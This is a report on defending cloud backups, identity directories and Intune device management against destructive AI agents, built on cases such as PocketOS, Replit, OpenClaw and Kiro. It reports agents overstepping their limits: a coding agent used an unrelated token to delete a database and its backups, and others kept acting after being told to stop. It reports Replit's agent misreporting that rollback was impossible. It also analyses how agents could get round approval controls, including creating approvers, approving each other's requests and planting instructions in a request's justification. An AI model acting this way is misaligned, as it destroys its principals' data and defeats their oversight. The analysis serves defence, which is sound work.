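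In other respects an agent could be worse. The intruders left failed sign-ins and other traces while breaking in, which a better-monitored company might have noticed. An agent already has a valid identity and works from its usual machine. The intruders also kept a copy of the data to bargain with, whereas there may be no copy after an agent deletes data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Actor Deletes Data and Backups Post-Exfiltration on Azure* quotes Sherrod DeGrippo, Microsoft's director of threat intelligence strategy, who expects other criminals to adopt the technique. Anyone who hijacks an agent with these rights could skip most of the work of breaking in.

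### Backups that nobody can delete early

Azure and AWS both offer backups that an administrator cannot destroy, but only in their strictest setting. An Azure backup vault can be not immutable, immutable, or immutable and locked, and an administrator can turn immutability off unless it is locked. Even a locked vault does not cover what Microsoft calls operational backups of files and disks.

AWS calls the equivalent feature Vault Lock. In governance mode, users with the right permissions can remove the lock. In compliance mode, neither users nor AWS can alter it after a grace period of at least 72 hours. An agent with rights over backups could remove the lock during the grace period, so a company should wait until the period ends before giving the agent those rights.

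Because the locks are so strict, an agent that locked the wrong data would leave the company with storage it could not clear. Azure allows retention periods of up to 400 years. Only people should have the right to lock or delete backups.

Immutability also protects only existing backups. An administrator can still stop new backups to an immutable Azure vault. If a company keeps each backup for 30 days, an agent that stops the backups leaves nothing to restore a month later. An independent daily check that a new backup has arrived would catch this early. Someone should also restore a backup from time to time, because the vault preserves damaged data too.

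The account that holds the vault is another weak point. A Japanese help page, Classmethod's *AWS Backup のバックアップボールトにボールトロックを設定した状態で AWS アカウントを削除するとボールトロックしたデータはどうなりますか?* (2025), quotes AWS's rule for closed accounts. AWS keeps the backups for 90 days and then deletes them, even if Vault Lock was on. Azure makes a similar exception when customers stop paying, and the ordinary terms of their contract then apply to their data. An agent that can close accounts or manage payments can therefore cause locked backups to be deleted, though people have weeks to notice if the provider's warnings reach them.

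### Backups in somebody else's account

Backups are harder for the agent to reach when they are in an account with a different owner. AWS's *Logically air-gapped vault* describes a vault that stores backups in an account owned by AWS's backup service. An air-gapped computer has no network connection, but "logically" means that only permissions isolate these backups. The vault is always in compliance mode and keeps each backup for at least seven days.

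By default, AWS also owns the key that encrypts the vault. Customers can supply their own, but anyone able to disable that key could probably make the backups unreadable. AWS recommends using its own key or, for customers who want to keep control, a key that belongs to a different account.

Microsoft's *About Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard* instead describes a separately owned resource that guards certain operations on an Azure backup vault, such as turning off soft delete. The vault's administrator needs temporary permission from the guard's owner to perform them. Microsoft considers this safest when the guard is in a different tenant, meaning a separate Entra directory. A guard in the victim's own directory would have done little against Storm-0501, because the intruders made themselves Owners of every subscription there. The guard also does not protect the original data.

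Safe backups are of little use while their owners cannot get at them. If an intruder gains root access to a company's backup account or management account, AWS explains, the backups remain but the company needs AWS's support staff to regain access. Railway's suspension and SSLMate's showed how much that kind of help can vary. In June 2025 AWS (2025) introduced multi-party approval for air-gapped vaults, which opens a way in from outside the lost account. AWS's *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults* sets out the procedure:

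1. Before any emergency, the company creates a second AWS organisation with its own logins. It names a team of approvers there and decides how many of them must agree.
2. An administrator of the account that owns the vault links the vault to this team.
3. In an emergency, somebody in a recovery account in the second organisation asks for access to the vault.
4. The approvers receive an email, log in to an AWS website and vote.
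5. If enough of them agree, the recovery account gets an access point to the vault. It can restore backups through this but cannot change or delete them.

An agent with full rights in the main organisation cannot remove the link alone, because the team has to approve the removal. The power to interfere now lies with the second organisation's administrators, who manage the team's membership. No agent should hold any rights in the second organisation, and its administrators should not use logins that depend on the main one.

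AWS stores the approval teams only in its Northern Virginia region, and approvers log in through its Identity Center service, so an outage in either could delay a recovery. An agent that manages the company's email could delete the requests before anybody reads them, so whoever starts a recovery should also telephone the approvers. According to later updates listed in AWS News Feed's *AWS Backup launches Multi-party approval support for logically air-gapped vaults* (2025), AWS has since added a one-time password, which helps only if the codes arrive somewhere that agents cannot read. If an intruder closes the account that owns the vault, even the approvers lose access once AWS's waiting period ends.

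### Restoring the directory

A company can recover all its data and still have an intruder's changes in its directory. To address this, Microsoft released a preview of Entra Backup and Recovery in March 2026 and made it generally available that summer. It copies users, groups, programs' identities and login rules once a day. Petri's *Microsoft Entra Backup and Recovery Helps Organizations Restore Critical Identity Data* reports that the copies now go back seven days, up from five in the preview. Microsoft (2026) is developing a 30-day version.

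Nobody in the customer's organisation can switch these backups off. Microsoft states that no user or application, whatever its role, can delete or modify them. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Low-Key Debut for Entra ID Backup and Recovery* (2026) found in a short trial of the preview that administrators could not change the time of the nightly copy.

This would undo several things an agent with the Global Administrator role could do to an emergency account, such as editing the exclusion group or adding a login rule without the exemption. But somebody has to sign in to start the recovery, so the feature cannot replace a working emergency account. According to Microsoft's preview documentation, the feature also cannot recover anything an administrator has permanently deleted. Microsoft therefore advises customers to combine it with protected actions, although that extra login check may not stop a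 program.

Any Global Administrator can run a recovery, so an agent that still held the role could use yesterday's backup to bring back settings that the rescuers had just corrected. The rescuers could also bring back bad settings by accident if they chose a backup made after the intruder arrived. Before restoring anything, they need to remove the agent's role and compare the backup with the current directory, which the recovery feature allows.

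### Code Spaces 2014: the intruder noticed

The closure of Code Spaces, a company that stored software projects for its customers, shows how much the order of such steps matters. *Code Spaces destroyed in wake of extortion demand* (Dissent, 2014) reposts the company's closure announcement. On 17 June 2014, somebody flooded the company's servers with traffic. The staff then found that an intruder had access to their Amazon control panel and had left messages there, which led to a demand for money.

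The staff changed the panel's passwords, but the intruder had already created several spare logins and, on seeing the attempt, began deleting things at random. By the time the staff regained the panel, the intruder had deleted all the company's disk snapshots, storage buckets and machine images, along with some of its disks and machines. Most of its backups were partly or wholly gone, including those it called offsite, which had evidently been reachable from the same panel. The episode lasted about 12 hours, and Code Spaces could not afford to continue operating.

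The company's short statement is the only evidence for the intruder's reasons, and an extortionist might have deleted the data anyway. But the timing is consistent with the deletion being a response to the staff's first move, which could not have worked while the spare logins existed. That move showed the intruder that the staff were fighting back but removed none of the intruder's permissions to destroy data.

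It is safer for responders to block deletions first. In AWS, the management account can apply a service control policy that forbids deletions throughout a member account, provided the intruder does not control the management account too. The same policy should forbid new logins and credentials. The responders can then list every identity that the intruder used or could have created, and cut them all off together before changing passwords one by one. Changing the hijacked account's password would have done little to stop Storm-0501, because the intruders could still have signed in as almost anybody else.

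A company can shut down the machines its own agents run on, which Code Spaces could not do with its attacker. It should disable all copies of an agent at once, along with any tokens, scheduled jobs or other agents they have created. An agent that has only made a mistake will not retaliate when it loses access, but a criminal who has hijacked one might.

An agent told to keep a service running might also replace a revoked credential with a new one, even with no hostile intent. Responders can rehearse for this by giving an agent that task in a test account and then trying to remove its access.

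## PocketOS 2026: a coding agent deleted a database and its backups

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The agent was doing routine work in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system where developers try out changes. It only had to read a file before it could delete the database, whereas Storm-0501 had to steal an account first. Neither PocketOS nor its hosting company, Railway, mentions an attacker. The data came back two days later from a copy that PocketOS could not see.

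### One request with a found token

The two companies blame different things but agree on the main events. PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It ran into a credential mismatch, where a login detail differs from the one a service expects. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the disk space where Railway kept the production database. It looked for a token that Railway's API would accept, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and deleted the volume with one request.

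Crane is also the source of the nine-second figure that most reports repeat. He does not say what he timed, but the API required no confirmation, so nobody had a chance to step in. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the request and the stored token. The API handled the request as it would one from a deployment script.

Crane stresses that PocketOS used the most capable model it could buy and had written safety rules into the project's settings. One rule, which the agent later quoted, prohibits destructive commands in git, the program developers use to track versions of their code, unless the user asks for them. A request to delete a volume is not a git command, so the rule, read literally, did not cover it. Better wording might have helped, as the explicit warnings did in Wang and colleagues' tests. Crane concludes that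 such rules are only advisory, and that the API and the token have to block destructive requests.

### Why a token for domain names could delete a database

Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains for PocketOS's services. He says Railway never warned him that the token could also delete volumes, and that he would not have stored it if he had known. Abdelwahab agrees that the token had the widest scope Railway offers, and that the easiest way to create one gave it more access than the work required.

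They disagree about whether PocketOS had a choice. Crane writes that nobody can limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists four levels of access:

- An account token works everywhere in the user's account, across every workspace the user belongs to.
- A workspace token works in one workspace.
- A project token works in one project, and the user can limit it to one environment.
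- OAuth lets an outside application act for a user, with the specific permissions that the user has granted.

Crane was therefore wrong about environments, but a narrower token might not have saved the database. Workspace and project tokens limit where a request works. PocketOS needed to change the domains of its live service, which was presumably in the same environment as the live database, so a token limited to that environment could probably still have deleted the volume. PocketOS needed a token that could only change domains, and Abdelwahab does not describe an ordinary token of that kind.

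The agent could reach the production database as soon as somebody saved the token where the agent could read it. A company can look for such tokens by searching the agent's machine for stored credentials and testing what each one can do, for example by trying to delete an empty test volume. Relying on a token's label is not enough, since Crane thought his token was for domains.

Keeping tokens off the machine is safer. Railway offers a service that gives agents a fixed set of tools. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects to open, and the agent's program receives short-lived tokens. But any agent that finds an old token on the disk can still call the API directly, as PocketOS's agent did when it bypassed Railway's safer routes. Abdelwahab's claim that the service makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is therefore too strong.

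### What happened to the backups

According to Crane, Railway kept the backups in the same volume as the database. He quotes Railway's documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups." Abdelwahab describes two sets of backups. Customers schedule one set, and Railway keeps the other, which it calls disaster backups, at another site whether or not the customer has scheduled any. The agent's request triggered a cascading delete, which also applies to everything attached to the deleted item. This made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard.

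Both accounts fit what Crane could see. He found no recent backup, and the newest copy he could restore was three months old. Abdelwahab does not say whether the scheduled backups were stored on the deleted volume. But Railway has since added a delay before it deletes backups too, which suggests the old request did more than hide them.

Crane contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, publicly on X within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. PocketOS had restored the old backup, and on Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars whose bookings were no longer in the system. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. PocketOS's newest customers were missing from the database, but the payment system kept charging them.

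*'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (6abc, 2026) reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, and that both men said the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in touch. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) shows Crane's post dated Monday, perhaps because of a time zone difference. *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* (Computing) also says the whole recovery took two days.

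Getting the attention of somebody who could order a restore therefore took nearly all of the two days. Crane's posts conflict on when Cooper knew. The long post quotes Cooper's reply that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible", while the later post says Cooper acted as soon as he found out.

Railway was in much the same position 25 days later, when it depended on an account manager at Google. Customers can ask their provider beforehand whether it keeps copies they cannot see, how old those copies are, and who can order a restore on a weekend. Crane wants providers to publish how quickly they will recover data. Computing reports that many users on X blamed PocketOS just as much, which had let an agent run where it could reach real data and had no recent copy anywhere else.

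### A customer had already found the gap

Railway's dashboard gave customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but its API deleted volumes immediately. On 13 April, before the PocketOS deletion, another customer deleted the wrong one of two volumes through the API and asked for help on Railway's forum (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the 48 hours applied only to the dashboard, and that the documentation said API deletions were immediate and permanent.

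The reply has no exact date on the forum. It describes immediate deletion as current behaviour, so it must have been posted between 13 April and the last days of the month, when Railway changed the API. The customer had also posted a duplicate marked urgent, antjanlaban's *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), and support staff probably did not leave it waiting for eleven days. So at least one employee most likely knew about the gap before 24 April, though Cooper's surprise suggests that nobody had told him it was dangerous.

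The employee did not mention disaster backups. If Railway keeps them for all customers, this customer's data may have been recoverable too, but nothing in the thread shows that anyone checked. The forum later marked the thread as solved because nobody had posted in it recently. Crane's complaint, by contrast, spread on X and Hacker News.

### What a 48-hour delay covers

Within days of the PocketOS deletion, Railway gave the API the same deletion delay as the dashboard. A reply to sungkhum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* confirms the change. The delay does not protect against every way of losing a database.

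| How somebody destroys the data | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the volume in the dashboard | 48 hours to undo | 48 hours to undo |
| Deletes the volume through the API | Immediate | 48 hours to undo |
| Runs a delete command inside the database | Immediate | Immediate |

The last row comes from a May 2026 case. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad had lost a business's bookings, customer records and accounts to a single database command, and asked for the disaster backup that Abdelwahab had described. The accepted reply was that Railway had recovered PocketOS from a snapshot because somebody had deleted a volume. In docrocket-mad's case the volume was intact, and Railway could not reverse a command that a user had run inside it.

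A coding agent often needs the database password, so it can do this kind of damage without a Railway token. docrocket-mad suggested that Railway's standard database come with a trigger against destructive commands or a regular export to separate storage. The export is the stronger protection, because an agent that administers the database could remove the trigger.

A two-day delay is also short. PocketOS lost its volume on a Friday afternoon, so the delay would have ended on Sunday afternoon. Crane noticed at once because the live service broke, but a company might not notice a missing archive until Monday. A longer delay uses more of the provider's storage and keeps data that a customer may have good reason to erase.

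Railway sends the restoration link to the account's email address, according to its automated reply in shawn-gay's *Postgres DB Recovery* (2026). An agent that sorts the mailbox could hide this message, as it could Google's warnings, although people can also undo a deletion in the dashboard. Whoever restores the volume should first revoke the agent's token. Locked immutable storage prevents deletion before the retention period ends, but Abdelwahab does not say whether a token holder can cut Railway's 48 hours short.

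Crane also wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, such as typing the volume's name or responding to a text message or email. But an agent can type a name, and it can answer an email if it has access to the mailbox. A prompt on a device outside the agent's control would meet his requirement, and so would approval by a second person. Amazon adopted second-person approval after an outage involving its coding agent Kiro. A delay requires less of people because nobody has to recognise the mistake before it happens.

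### The written "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane presents this as "the agent on the record, in writing".

The text is poor evidence of why the agent acted. A language model generates an answer to fit the question, and this question came from an angry user who assumed the agent was at fault. AI Weirdness' *chatgpt will apologize for anything* illustrates this with a request for ChatGPT to revisit advice it had never given, to hire a giraffe as a startup's chief executive.

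Some of the confession can still be useful, because Crane could compare the rules it quotes with the project's settings, and says they are consistent. Its account of guessing is harder to check, because the model wrote it afterwards and nothing connects it to the process that produced the request. Abdelwahab's view that the agent judged deletion a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated is also an inference from what the agent did. A log of the files and settings that the agent read beforehand would be better evidence. If it showed that the agent took the volume's identifier from the staging settings, a mix-up between environments would be more likely.

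### The lost television season

Reports of agent damage can also be wrong about whether an agent was involved. On 14 October 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) summarised a story from the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet. Unnamed sources had told the paper that a production company let an AI agent into the server holding the finished edit of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*, and the agent deleted the whole season. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical breakdown but said it knew nothing about any AI involvement.

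Tom's Hardware covered the story the next day under the headline *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, although the article also reported TV4's finding that the cause was "the human factor". According to Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, TV4's investigation found that the show was deleted through human error, that a backup had failed, and that no AI was involved. The raw footage survived, so editors are re-editing the season for a launch in 2027.

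None of these articles contains technical evidence for either version. A named broadcaster's investigation is still better evidence than anonymous sources, and the case does not belong on a list of agent incidents. A deletion log kept on another system could have quickly shown which version was correct, if agents and people used separate accounts.

### Replit 2025: the agent said rollback was impossible

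The PocketOS agent's explanation came after the damage and did not delay the recovery, but a false status report can. Replit's agent deleted a production database in July 2025. When the customer, Jason Lemkin, asked whether he could get the data back, the agent told him that rollback did not work for databases and that it had destroyed every version. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) quotes his post of 19 July: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

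He could have found the right answer in Replit's documentation, which already stated that a rollback includes database changes, as The Stack's *vibe coding ceo deletes production database* (2025) shows. According to NDTV (2025), Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, also pointed to a one-click restore from backups and said the company was working to separate development databases from production ones.

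Lemkin lost little time because he tried the rollback anyway. Someone who believed the agent might have started rebuilding the database by hand, perhaps overwriting what was left. A false report of successful backups would be worse, because a company that trusts it may find out only in an emergency that it has none. Lemkin had complained the day before that the agent was producing fake data and fake reports.

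Checking the provider's dashboard is better than asking the agent, but Railway's dashboard also gave the wrong impression after the PocketOS deletion. The surest check is to try restoring the backup to a separate location, so that a bad copy does not overwrite anything. Before attempting it, responders should save the agent's conversation, which may be the best record of what the agent did. A Replit rollback also affects the conversation, according to documentation quoted by The Stack.

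### OpenClaw 2026: typed messages did not stop the agent

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI director at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. OpenClaw is a program that runs on its owner's computer and takes instructions through a messaging app. The agent began deleting emails without her approval.

Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes her screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what the agent was doing. Over the next three minutes she typed "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept running commands. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026) quotes another screenshot, in which she told the agent that it had stopped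 only when she "killed all the processes on the host".

Yue explained that the method had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software shortens a long conversation so the model can continue working, and her instruction not to act was lost. This is her own diagnosis, but it is plausible. It also means that the agent's later promise not to do this again gives little assurance, because a restriction that exists only in the conversation can be lost when the conversation is shortened. A login that let the agent read mail but not delete it would have stayed in force.

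The stop messages probably failed for a different reason. According to release notes from OpenClaw (2026), the version numbered 24 February added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that make the software abort a run. Earlier versions apparently passed such messages to the agent as ordinary text. OpenClaw's current documentation lists twenty English phrases, including all three of Yue's commands. Each works only as a standalone message, so "stop, that's my real inbox" would still reach the agent as ordinary text.

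According to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, the software now passes messages sent while the agent is working to the model between steps by default, but they do not interrupt a command that is already running. One of the commands in Yue's screenshot carried a note to keep looping until all the old mail was gone. A message would have had to wait for a loop like that to finish.

Even a message that arrives in time may not stop the agent. Crane describes a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A stop control should therefore act on the program that runs the agent and not depend on the model's response. According to Replit's *Message Queue*, follow-up messages wait until the agent has finished its turn, while a separate Stop button interrupts it.

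Yue could end the processes because the computer was within running distance. A company whose agents run in a rented data centre needs a remote stop control, and should test it while an agent is running a long command. Stopping the agent does not cancel requests it has already sent. If it has deleted a Railway volume, for example, somebody still has to undo the deletion before the 48 hours run out.

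## Amazon's Kiro outage and the Stryker wipe: when a second approver helps

Amazon adopted second-person approval a few months before the PocketOS deletion, after an outage in December 2025. The outage affected AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one region of mainland China.

### The outage at Amazon

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the Financial Times report, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a live system. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon treated the agent as an extension of its operator, with the same permissions. Such changes normally require a second person's approval, but in this case the engineer did not need it.

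Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, not AI. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected. Amazon added that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem.

Despite their different tones, both accounts blame overly broad permissions. Amazon also does not dispute that Kiro took part, since it called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. A person could misuse a role with such permissions, as Amazon says, but an agent looking for a way to finish its task is more likely to try excess rights than an engineer, who may hold them for years without noticing.

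Amazon also pointed out that Kiro requests authorisation before every action by default. But the request goes to the person who started the agent. That person wants the task finished and may turn the requests off, as the three developers in Salomon and colleagues' case did.

After the outage, Amazon introduced "mandatory peer review for production access". The Stack noted that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers agents. It is also unclear whether the peer approves only the engineer's access to the live system or each destructive change. If the peer approves only access, an agent in the engineer's session can still delete anything the engineer's role allows. A peer who reviewed each destructive change would have seen the deletion, but a hurried one might have approved it, because deleting and recreating an environment is an ordinary way to repair a cloud system.

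Whether Amazon went further is disputed. After outages of Amazon's retail site in March 2026, the Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Amazon called reports of new approval requirements false, but acknowledged one incident in which an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A reviewer who checked the advice against the same wiki would probably have agreed with it, so reviewers also need a separate source of information.

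An agent that inherits its operator's rights is especially dangerous during an emergency, because an engineer who signs in to an emergency account on a laptop where a coding agent is running may give that agent the strongest rights in the company. The emergency workstation should therefore have no agent on it.

### Stryker: 80,000 devices in three hours

On 11 March 2026, intruders wiped devices belonging to Stryker, a US medical technology company, through the company's own device management system, Microsoft Intune. Intune lets an administrator remotely erase a lost or stolen laptop.

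The intruders wiped nearly 80,000 devices between 5:00 and 8:00 UTC, according to a BleepingComputer news report cited by the security company SOCRadar. BleepingComputer attributed the figure to a person familiar with the investigation. The attackers claimed more than 200,000. *CISA Got It Partially Right. Here's What They Missed* (McMurry, 2026) repeats the larger figure as fact, but the attackers had an obvious reason to exaggerate. Even the smaller figure averages about seven devices a second.

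ThaiCERT's *Stryker Hit by Cyberattack via Microsoft Systems* reports that the intruders took over administrator accounts, created new Global Administrator accounts and then sent the wipe commands. Investigators found no malware. The law firm blog Alston Privacy names the attackers as Handala, a pro-Iranian group with links to Iran's intelligence ministry. SOCRadar notes that Stryker has not confirmed the full sequence of events.

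An agent that manages a company's laptops could send the same commands, by mistake or otherwise. A mass wipe can also hinder recovery by erasing the emergency workstation, the phones on which administrators receive alerts, and any recovery instructions saved on a laptop. *Hardening Intune* (Perez, 2026) therefore suggests keeping at least one recovery workstation out of Intune. Somebody then has to update that machine by hand. It would also fail any login rule that requires a device managed by Intune, though the emergency accounts should be exempt from such rules.

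### How Microsoft's second approval works

Within days, Microsoft (2026) advised customers to turn on Multi Admin Approval, an Intune feature that makes certain changes wait for a second administrator. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), repeated the advice on 18 March. CISA had recommended the feature a year earlier in *Enable Multiple Administrative Approval (MAA) for Access Policies* (2025), warning that it delays changes and that badly chosen approvers can let harmful ones through.

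Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval* describes the procedure:

1. The organisation creates an access policy for one type of change, such as wiping devices, and names a group of approvers.
2. An administrator who wants to make that change gives a reason, and Intune holds the request.
3. A different administrator from the approver group approves or rejects it.
4. The first administrator confirms the approved request, and Intune carries it out.

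No administrator can approve their own request, not even a Global Administrator.

The feature covers wiping, retiring and deleting devices, as well as scripts, apps and several kinds of policy. A customer on a Microsoft (2026) forum pointed out that it did not cover Autopilot reset, which erases a device to prepare it for reuse and can do as much damage in bulk. The feature also applies only inside Intune, so it would not stop an agent from deleting an emergency account in Entra or a backup in Azure.

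Until June 2026, Intune's Multi Admin Approval did not apply to programs that sign in under their own identity either. Reinhard (2026), in *Multi Admin Approval in Intune*, warned in April that such a program could wipe devices without approval. Microsoft now requires approval for these programs' requests too, as Reinhard (2026) explains in *Intune Multi Admin Approval Now Enforced on Graph API Calls*. Microsoft does not allow programs to approve anything.

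A company can still exempt a program if a second administrator agrees. Reinhard suggests this for trusted, unattended automation but warns that every exempt program bypasses the protection. An agent looks a lot like trusted automation, so a busy administrator might well exempt one. Even if nobody does, an agent that manages application credentials could impersonate an exempt program.

### An administrator who can create an approver

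The day after CISA's alert, McMurry objected that an intruder with Global Administrator rights could create a second account, make it an approver and use it to approve the wipe, so Multi Admin Approval would have delayed the attack by "maybe five minutes". Reinhard made the same objection in April, but also wrote that requiring approval for wipes would have stopped the Stryker attack. Reinhard's two claims are hard to reconcile, because the intruders had reportedly already created new Global Administrators. Nothing would have prevented them from joining the approver group, though they might have overlooked it or run out of time.

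Microsoft's documentation partly answers the objection. It lists access policies among the protected changes, and Reinhard's July article says changes to them always need approval. An administrator should therefore not be able to switch the rule off alone, contrary to what Reinhard wrote in April. Changes to Intune's roles also need approval if the organisation creates a policy for them.

The list does not include the approver group's membership. That group is an Entra security group, and someone with permission to manage it can add a member without going through Intune's approval process.

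Who has that right depends on the type of group. According to Microsoft's tables of role permissions, an Intune Administrator can edit the members of ordinary security groups, so an agent with that role could add a second account to the approvers without being a Global Administrator. Reinhard recommends a role-assignable group, which an Intune Administrator cannot edit. He mentions this only in brackets in a list of prerequisites, though it matters more than most of the settings that get their own section. A restricted container would also keep lesser administrators out, but a Global Administrator can bypass either protection.

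| What the agent controls | Can it wipe devices without another person's agreement? |
|---|---|
| An Intune role that can request wipes | No |
| That role and the approver group's membership | Yes, if it can also sign in to a second user account |
| A program exempt from approval, with the right to wipe | Yes, because no approval applies |
| Global Administrator | Yes, by creating an approver |

The agent needs a user account for the approval because programs cannot approve requests. An agent with the Global Administrator role can easily get one by creating the account and choosing its password. It can usually register the second login factor too, as Storm-0501 did.

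Microsoft also describes a circular dependency in the feature. If an organisation requires approval for role changes before giving the approvers their own role, nobody can approve the change that would fix this. Microsoft tells administrators to delete the policy that protects roles, wait three to five minutes and then correct the roles, but its instructions do not mention a second approval for the deletion. If the deletion needs one, the organisation may remain stuck; otherwise, an agent could remove the protection in the same way. A company should check whether the deletion needs approval in a test directory before relying on the feature.

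McMurry also proposes an automatic cut-off that would end an account's sessions if it wiped five devices within 15 minutes. At the average rate at Stryker, five wipes took less than a second, so even a cut-off that needed a minute to act would have limited the loss to roughly 450 devices. The cut-off therefore protects better than approval against an intruder who has already created an approver.

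The details need changing for agents. An agent that runs as a program can request a new token after losing the old one, so the cut-off has to disable its identity. McMurry would also end the sessions of everyone who had recently activated a powerful role, which in an emergency probably includes the people responding to it. An agent could keep interrupting them by wiping a few test devices at a time to trigger the cut-off. Emergency accounts with permanent roles would keep their sessions because they never activate a role.

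### Two agents reviewing each other

A company that finds human approval too slow may want a second agent to approve actions instead. Gekker and colleagues' argument about shared blind spots applies most strongly when both agents are copies of one model. If one copy proposes a deletion, a second copy with the same information will probably approve it for the same reasons.

A reviewer's overall error rate therefore matters less than how often it misses the other agent's mistakes. As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent makes a harmful request in 2% of its tasks. If an unrelated reviewer approves 10% of those requests, harm occurs in 0.2% of tasks. If the reviewer is a copy that shares the agent's misjudgement and approves 80% of them, harm occurs in 1.6% of tasks, not much less than the 2% without review. A good score on a general test of reviewing is thus weak evidence of a reviewer's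 value.

Some evidence suggests that the problem is real. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) summarises a study by Gu and colleagues of six multi-agent systems on 3,600 medical cases. Agents with the same weaknesses confidently agreed on wrong answers, and their discussions suppressed a correct minority view in 24% to 38% of cases, depending on the dataset. These percentages may not carry over to infrastructure changes. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) treats joint failure among agents that share a model as already established. Its experiment varied the degree of sharing over 18,000 simulated tasks.

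Using a different model for the review should help, though perhaps less than one might expect. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents can also share blind spots through related training or a common prompt. It adds that an agent tends to treat a request from another agent as already authorised. Human colleagues do this too, but they can telephone the person who supposedly made the request.

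Agents may also approve each other's requests without anyone planning it. According to an analysis quoted in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), people cannot approve their own requests, but agents can, "by routing through each other". Suppose two Intune administrators each run an agent inside their own signed-in session, much as Amazon's engineer reportedly ran Kiro. One agent submits a wipe and the other approves it. Intune records two administrators, although neither has read the request. Requiring a touch on a hardware key for each approval, rather than only at the start of the session, would bring a person back into the process.

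A hijacked agent could even attack an AI reviewer. Intune asks the requester for a free-text justification for a change, which the reviewer would have to read. An attacker could fill it with hidden instructions to approve the request.

AI can still be useful here if it only adds information. For instance, it could tell the human approver that a device on the wipe list is the emergency workstation. It should not be able to reject requests either, because it could then block the rescuers' changes.

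### Human approvers who stop reading

People can approve harmful requests too, especially after seeing hundreds of harmless ones. The habit that made the hospital override routine could also affect an approver at a company that runs many agents.

The software that runs agents does little to prevent this. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) examined ten such programs. Flooding could be measured in seven of them, and none of the seven limited the number of approval requests in a single run. A long task with a request at every step wears approvers down even if the agent isn't trying to.

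The researchers also found that careful reading is sometimes not enough, because in four of the eight programs where they could measure it, something could change the action after the person had approved it. They built a gateway that writes each action in a fixed form and displays it on the approver's phone. A passkey on the phone signs that exact description, and the gateway carries out only the stored version. The gateway prevented substitutions in tests where ordinary approval allowed them every time. The 27,108 trials were scripted, so they are good evidence that the gateway executes what the phone signed, but they didn't test whether people would read the description before approving it.

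Microsoft's API is worth testing in a similar way. After an administrator approves a program's request, the program sends it again with an approval code. Microsoft's instructions do not mention a check that the second request matches the first. A company could have one harmless script approved, then submit a different harmless script with the same code to see whether Intune accepts it.

Approvers also depend heavily on what the requester tells them. Intune does not notify approvers of new requests, so the requester has to contact them. If the requester is an agent, it can write a convincing message. Approvers should look at the devices or settings that will change before they read the reason. Reinhard suggests building automatic notifications, which would help as long as agents cannot edit the notifications.

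If someone has approved 400 harmless requests, that record doesn't show whether they read the requests or would approve anything. The company can test this by occasionally submitting a request that approvers should refuse, such as one to wipe a spare laptop labelled as the recovery workstation. It also helps to require a second person's approval only before changes that are hard to undo. Kiro asks before every action by default, which may suit the person supervising it but would quickly exhaust a second approver.

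### When a second approver protects a recovery path

Approval is most useful for the few changes that would destroy the break-glass path, such as deleting backups, removing an emergency account or wiping the recovery workstation. It helps only if no agent can choose the approvers or obtain a role that can. Perez's settings nearly meet this condition. The approvers are two or three senior administrators who do not run Intune from day to day, and anyone who wants to activate the Global Administrator role needs approval and keeps the role for at most an hour. An agent would therefore need a real approver's consent to create a false one, unless it could reach an account that already has the role. AWS's recovery teams for backups are better protected because their membership is managed in a separate organisation.

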